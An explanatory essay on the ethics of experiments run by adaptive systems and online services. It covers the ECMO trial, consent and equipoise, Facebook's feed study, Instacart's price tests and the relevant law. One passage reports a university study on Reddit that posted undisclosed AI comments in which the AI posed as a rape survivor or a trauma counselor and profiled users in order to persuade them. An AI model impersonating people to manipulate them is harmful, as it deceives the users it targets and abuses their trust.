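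Users benefit from earlier exploration only if they stay and the system finds something that suits them. If bad recommendations drive users away, those who received the worst ones are the least likely to benefit. In the Yahoo simulation, the minority contributed to learning throughout but ended up with articles that mostly suited other people. And if a patient has a stroke because of an experimental reminder, better reminders later can't make up for the harm.

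An operator could instead pay people to explore, an approach some researchers have studied. Mansour and colleagues point out that money doesn't fully make up for a bad outcome in a medical trial, and that payments may attract mainly poorer patients, who would then bear more of the risk.

If the users a system explores on are neither paid nor given a fair chance of benefiting later, the case for exploring on them rests on adding up gains and losses across different people. On a large service, that can justify almost any early loss. If 1,000 of these users each lose 8 units and ten million later users each gain 0.001, the total rises by 2,000. This lowers regret, but someone who thinks tiny gains for many people can't justify a serious loss for a few would reject the trade.

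## Consent, review and law

Someone who objects to making a few users worse off to benefit many might still accept exploration if those few agreed to it, or if nobody knew beforehand which option was worse. Medicine made both conditions into rules long before web services began running experiments on their users.

### Equipoise and the ECMO trial

A doctor who believes one treatment is better seems to wrong a patient by randomly assigning them to the other. The usual answer is that a trial needs *equipoise*, or genuine uncertainty about which treatment is better. In a version Freedman proposed in 1987, the uncertainty must be among experts as a whole, so a doctor with a hunch may still enroll patients.

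Equipoise can disappear during a trial. If early results give an 80% chance that treatment A is better, Thompson sampling still assigns one patient in five to B, the treatment that is probably worse, while an even split assigns half.

Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) uses a machine to add oxygen to the blood outside the body. By 1985, several hospitals had reported that at least 80% of newborns with a severe lung condition survived on it, whereas conventional treatment had long had a death rate of at least 80%. Pawel and Held (2025) recount in *Stabilizing Thompson Sampling with Null Hypothesis Bayesian Response-Adaptive Randomization* that the doctors who ran a randomised trial were already convinced that more babies would die in the control group, so they chose an adaptive rule called *randomised play-the-winner*.

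The rule works like an urn that starts with one ball for each treatment. The doctors draw a ball, give the baby that treatment and put the ball back. If the baby survives, they add a ball for the same treatment, and if the baby dies, they add one for the other. The first baby drew ECMO and survived, and the second drew conventional treatment and died. The urn then held three ECMO balls and one conventional ball, and *Evidence and Ethics in Medicine* (Worrall, 2008) explains that it became more biased with each survivor. The next ten babies all got ECMO and survived, and the trial stopped.

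The rule gave all but one of the babies the treatment that the doctors thought better, but this left only one baby in the control group. If the treatments were equally good and exactly one of the twelve babies was bound to die, a randomly chosen control baby would have a one-in-twelve chance of being the one who died.

A Bayesian analysis of so few patients depends heavily on the prior. Pawel and Held found a 99% chance that ECMO was better when they treated every survival rate as equally likely beforehand, but only 86% when they gave a 50% prior probability to no difference. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) uses a prior for conventional treatment equivalent to data on 20 earlier babies, four of whom survived. With that prior and a uniform one for ECMO, the chance that ECMO isn't better falls to about two in a million.

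Those older survival rates turned out to be too low. In a second trial, in Boston, 28 of 29 babies survived on ECMO, but so did six of the ten on conventional treatment. *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) in pediatric congenital heart disease* reports these figures and cites a review of four trials in which survival was 77% with ECMO and 44% with conventional treatment. ECMO did save lives, but the survival rate on conventional treatment was about twice the rate assumed in the prior.

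According to *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, the 11-to-1 split helped motivate the Boston trial, and the controversy discouraged adaptive allocation for about 20 years. *Efficient randomized-adaptive designs* (2009) reports that a later British trial split 185 babies almost evenly. Of the 92 babies on conventional treatment, 54 died, compared with 30 of the 93 in the ECMO group. The adaptive rule had kept most babies in its own trial off conventional treatment, but it produced too little evidence to do the same for babies in later trials.

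*Pediatric ECMO Research* notes that both American trials drew criticism for how they obtained consent. In Boston, doctors asked for consent only from parents whose babies had been randomly assigned to ECMO, so parents in the control group didn't know their child was in a trial.

### What regulators ask of adaptive trials

The simplest repairs to adaptive allocation are to split patients evenly at the start and to cap the probabilities, for example at 10% and 90%. Pawel and Held propose a third, which reserves some prior probability for the treatments being equally good. The next patient then gets the new treatment with probability

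$$\pi = P(\text{new is better}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(\text{no difference})$$

If there is a 20% chance that the new treatment is better, a 30% chance that it is worse and a 50% chance that there is no difference, π, the probability of assigning a patient to the new treatment, is 45%. Thompson sampling, which ignores the possibility of no difference, would use 40%. In Pawel and Held's simulations, rules that shifted patients more aggressively towards the better treatment often gave less reliable estimates and more false positives.

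The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) permits adaptive allocation. In its nonbinding 2019 guidance on adaptive designs, the agency asks sponsors to fix the adaptation rule before the trial starts, control the risk of false conclusions and estimate the treatment effect reliably. It also asks them to keep interim comparisons from anyone who could bias the trial. That is hard when the rule favors the treatment that is doing better, as play-the-winner does, because a doctor who sees ten babies in a row get ECMO can guess the results.

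In January 2026, the FDA published draft guidance on Bayesian methods in trials of drugs and biological products, asking sponsors to justify their priors and examine how the design would perform under different assumptions. Doing this for the ECMO trial would have shown in advance that twelve patients might not settle the question for people with different priors.

### Carrying the rules over to services

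A web company would struggle to ask for consent as a hospital does. Google ran 100 to 200 experiments a day in 2011 (Meyer, 2018, *Ethical Considerations When Companies Study*), and no user would read that many consent forms. Companies instead rely on their terms of service, which few people read and which rarely identify a particular test or let users opt out of it.

*Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology* (Mollen, 2024) argues that nothing justifies holding similar experiments to such different ethical standards. Ethical duties tend to depend on the institution and its funding, not the risk to participants. A university researcher may therefore need approval for a test that a company can run without asking anyone. Mollen adds that partnerships between universities and companies make it possible to evade review, since the company can run the part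 that would otherwise need it.

Bird and colleagues apply three principles of research ethics to systems that run experiments autonomously. Respect for persons means protecting users' autonomy, beneficence means minimizing their risk, and justice means distributing the risk fairly, which a system that only minimizes regret may fail to do. They also warn that some common safeguards are hard to apply to these systems. Prior review is one example, because a board can approve a plan to show two messages to equal groups, but a bandit determines who sees which message only after it starts running.

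A 2023 framework for A/B tests adapts the medical principles of autonomy, fairness, avoiding harm and doing good. It relaxes equipoise, because a strict version would block most product tests, but it still treats a test as unfair when clear evidence shows that one version leads to better outcomes. It puts more weight on consent when a company changes something users can't see, such as a ranking algorithm, than when it changes a button. It also lists 15 questions for the company to answer in a short record of each test.

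For tests with more than minimal risk, the framework recommends a review board of employees and outsiders. If the outsiders take too long, the employees may unanimously approve a test without them. This exception makes the proposal easier for companies to adopt, but it weakens the independence outsiders are meant to provide.

### Facebook and Reddit

Facebook's best-known experiment had no independent review. For one week in January 2012, the company filtered the news feeds of 689,003 users, hiding some positive posts from one group and some negative posts from another. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts. None of the users knew about the experiment or could opt out.

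The study appeared in 2014 with co-authors from Cornell University. Cornell's review board had decided that the project fell outside its remit because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. After a public outcry, the journal published an expression of concern. The journal accepted that Facebook did not have to follow the federal rules on human research, but said that Facebook's methods may not have fully respected informed consent and the chance to opt out. Facebook announced a stricter internal review process later that year.

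Researchers at the University of Zurich ran an intrusive experiment on Reddit users even though the study had an ethics review. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they posted more than 1,700 AI-generated comments arguing with people on r/changemyview, a forum where users invite others to change their minds. In some comments, the AI posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counselor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some, another model first used the recipient's earlier posts to guess their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics. The forum banned undisclosed AI comments, and its users didn't know about the study.

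The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. According to the forum's moderators, the researchers later switched to personalised arguments without consulting the committee again. The moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended and made it public in April 2025. Reddit threatened legal action, the university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish its results. The university said its committee would review such studies more strictly.

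No outsider could have stopped Facebook. The Zurich committee gave sensible advice but couldn't enforce it or keep up with changes to the design. Adaptive systems make keeping up a routine problem, because their behavior is supposed to change after approval.

### The case for experiments

If Facebook had changed the feed for everyone without measuring the effect, it would have needed no ethics review and might have attracted little protest. A post from the Petrie-Flom Center (2015) at Harvard Law School calls this the "A/B illusion", in which people see risk and unequal power in an experiment but overlook both when a powerful person imposes an untested change on everybody.

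Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *Objecting to Experiments That Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments*, with 16 studies and 5,873 participants. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow a safety checklist. The director could print it on the doctors' badges, hang it as a poster, or assign patients at random to the two arrangements and keep the better one. Participants rated running the experiment as less appropriate than imposing either policy without a test.

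This argument is strong when both options are acceptable and nobody knows which is better. A service that never tests message B can't find out what it loses by showing everyone message A. But the argument doesn't apply when one of the options is unacceptable. Few people would want Reddit to post comments from invented rape survivors as a general policy, so testing the idea on a few hundred users doesn't make it acceptable.

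It is also unclear how general the aversion to experiments is. Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn, in *Critical Condition*, found that people disliked companies' experiments no more than they disliked the worst option being tested. On that evidence, a company could avoid many objections by testing only options it would be willing to defend giving to everyone.

People who accept an experiment may still want to know about it. In *Public Attitudes Towards Social Media Field Experiments*, Straub, Burton and colleagues (2024) surveyed 499 American users of Facebook, X or Reddit. Respondents generally found four published experiments somewhat acceptable. When rating what affected their level of concern, 38.3% called participants' awareness of the study extremely important, compared with 21.2% for the kind of data collected and 11.2% for how long researchers collected it.

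Straub later wrote in *Stop digital platforms treating people as lab rats* that nearly 40% of users "most value transparency". The survey doesn't quite support this, because respondents rated each factor separately and could rate several as extremely important. They also came from an online panel and answered questions about academic research, so the survey is only indirect evidence about company tests.

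Telling people beforehand can spoil some experiments. For example, shoppers may behave differently if they know a price is a test. A service could instead explain the test afterwards, or announce that it runs tests of a certain kind and let people opt out. In *Participatory approaches should be used to address the ethics of social media*, Straub and Burton (2025) argue that users should help set such rules through citizen juries and advisory boards. They note that calls for new guidelines on social media experiments have so far had no lasting effect.

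### Instacart's price tests

In 2025, Consumer Reports and two other nonprofits investigated prices on Instacart, an American grocery delivery service, by having 437 volunteers put the same items from the same stores into their carts at the same time. About three quarters of the items appeared at more than one price, and some at five. Godoy of Reuters reported that some shoppers saw prices up to 23% higher than others, and that the cost of the same list at the same store differed by 7% on average.

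The price differences came from Eversight, an Instacart tool that let retailers run random price tests to see how shoppers responded. Instacart's website had said shoppers were not aware of these experiments. The company defended the tests by saying they assigned prices at random and didn't use shoppers' personal data.

If that is true, Instacart didn't use its records to charge more to people who seemed willing to pay more. But random assignment can spread the extra cost evenly or unevenly. Suppose a test raises an item's price by 10% for half of shoppers, and each shopper buys 20 equally expensive items. If the system draws a price separately for each item, about 96% of shoppers pay between 3% and 7% extra. If it makes one draw per shopper, half of them pay 10% extra on everything and the other half pay nothing extra. Shoppers who always get the higher price would have good reason to object,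 even though the assignment is random.

The investigators' widely quoted estimate that the price differences could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year likewise holds only if the family keeps getting the higher prices. If families were randomly assigned new prices each week, most of the differences between them would even out, although the average price could still be higher than before.

On December 22, 2025, about two weeks after the investigation appeared, Instacart ended all price tests on individual items. Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers* reports that retailers and brands may still test promotions and discounts. These tests can still result in shoppers paying different prices for the same item. Offering half of shoppers a 50-cent discount on a $5.50 item produces the same two prices as testing $5.00 against $5.50.

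Reuters reported on December 17 that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, was investigating the pricing tool. The FTC told Consumer Reports that it doesn't comment on possible investigations but was "disturbed" by what it had read. As of January 8, 2026, the FTC had announced no charges over the price tests. Also in December, Instacart agreed to refund customers $60 million to settle a separate FTC case about delivery fees and subscriptions.

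### What the law covers

The main US rule on human research, the *Common Rule*, generally requires informed consent and approval by a review board. It covers studies that participating federal agencies conduct or fund, and defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. A grocery company's price tests meet neither condition if the company pays for them itself and uses the results only to set prices. When the rule does apply, a board can waive consent if the risk is minimal, the study would be impracticable without the waiver and certain other conditions hold.

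This narrow reach has exceptions. Companies that test drugs or medical devices must follow the FDA's own rules on consent and review, whoever pays for the research. Maryland also applies the federal standards to all human research in the state, including privately funded work. It could still be hard to show that an ordinary A/B test counts as research.

Articles 60 and 61 of the EU AI Act deal with testing AI systems on people under real-world conditions. They apply to certain high-risk uses, such as hiring, education and credit. A developer who wants to run such a test outside an official supervised trial scheme must:

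- submit a plan to the national authority, get its approval and register the test
- limit the test to six months, with one possible extension of six more
- get informed consent, with a narrow exception for law enforcement
- let people withdraw at any time without giving a reason
- make sure that someone can reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

These conditions are much stricter than those most companies now face, but they don't cover much of the exploration that services do. Ranking news and setting grocery prices are not generally on the high-risk list. And Article 60 covers testing before a system goes on the market or into service, while a bandit keeps experimenting for as long as it runs.

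New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, which took effect in November 2025, requires companies to tell consumers clearly when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. It doesn't ban such prices or require a notice for a price chosen purely at random. Instacart's account of how it set prices in its tests therefore matters legally as well as ethically.

On January 8, 2026, New York's attorney general asked Instacart for information about its pricing and its agreements with 14 retailers and brands. The attorney general said shoppers could reach the company's disclosures only by clicking on fine print. The One Fair Price Act, a federal bill then before a Senate committee, would prohibit companies from using personal data to set individualized prices.

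### Turning rules into permitted actions

The operators of a learning system have to translate each rule in a consent form or statute into a condition that the software checks before it chooses an action, because the algorithm can't interpret the documents.

| Rule | What the software does |
|---|---|
| Ethics review | chooses only from messages or prices that reviewers have approved |
| Consent | gives the baseline to anyone who hasn't agreed or has withdrawn |
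| New York's pricing law | shows a notice whenever personal data affect the price |
| EU testing rules | takes no action whose effect nobody can reverse or disregard |
| Equipoise | drops an option once the evidence against it reaches a set level |

Suppose reviewers approve prices of $4.75, $5.00 and $5.25 for an item that normally costs $5.00. A shopper who has opted out sees only $5.00. For everyone else, Thompson sampling draws a response function as usual but chooses only among the three approved prices. If the operator later adds purchase history to the context, the prices depend on personal data, and the operator must show shoppers in New York a notice that an algorithm set the price using that data.

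These conditions should restrict which actions the system can choose, not merely lower the reward for violating them. If the system only subtracts a $1 penalty for ignoring an opt-out, it will ignore the opt-out whenever the estimated gain is more than $1.

A list of single actions also doesn't cover harm that builds up. Sending someone ten reminders in one day, or charging the same family the highest price every week, may be unacceptable even if each reminder and each price is acceptable on its own. The software therefore has to check what each person has already received. Bahar and colleagues argue for individual guarantees of this kind because maximizing total welfare can damage users' trust.

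A list of approved outputs is impractical for a language model because nobody can approve every sentence in advance. Reviewers can ban categories of reply, such as claims to be a real person, but another model or a human then has to decide whether a given reply breaks the ban, and either may be wrong.

Some conditions also conflict. The probability floors described earlier keep records useful by giving every option to some users, but equipoise requires the operator to drop an option once it is clearly worse. To resolve this, the operator can remove the floor when the evidence reaches the set level, but the prior still affects when that happens. If the level had been 95% in the ECMO trial, the twelve babies' results would have ended conventional treatment under Pawel and Held's uniform prior, but not under the prior that gave a 50% chance to no difference.
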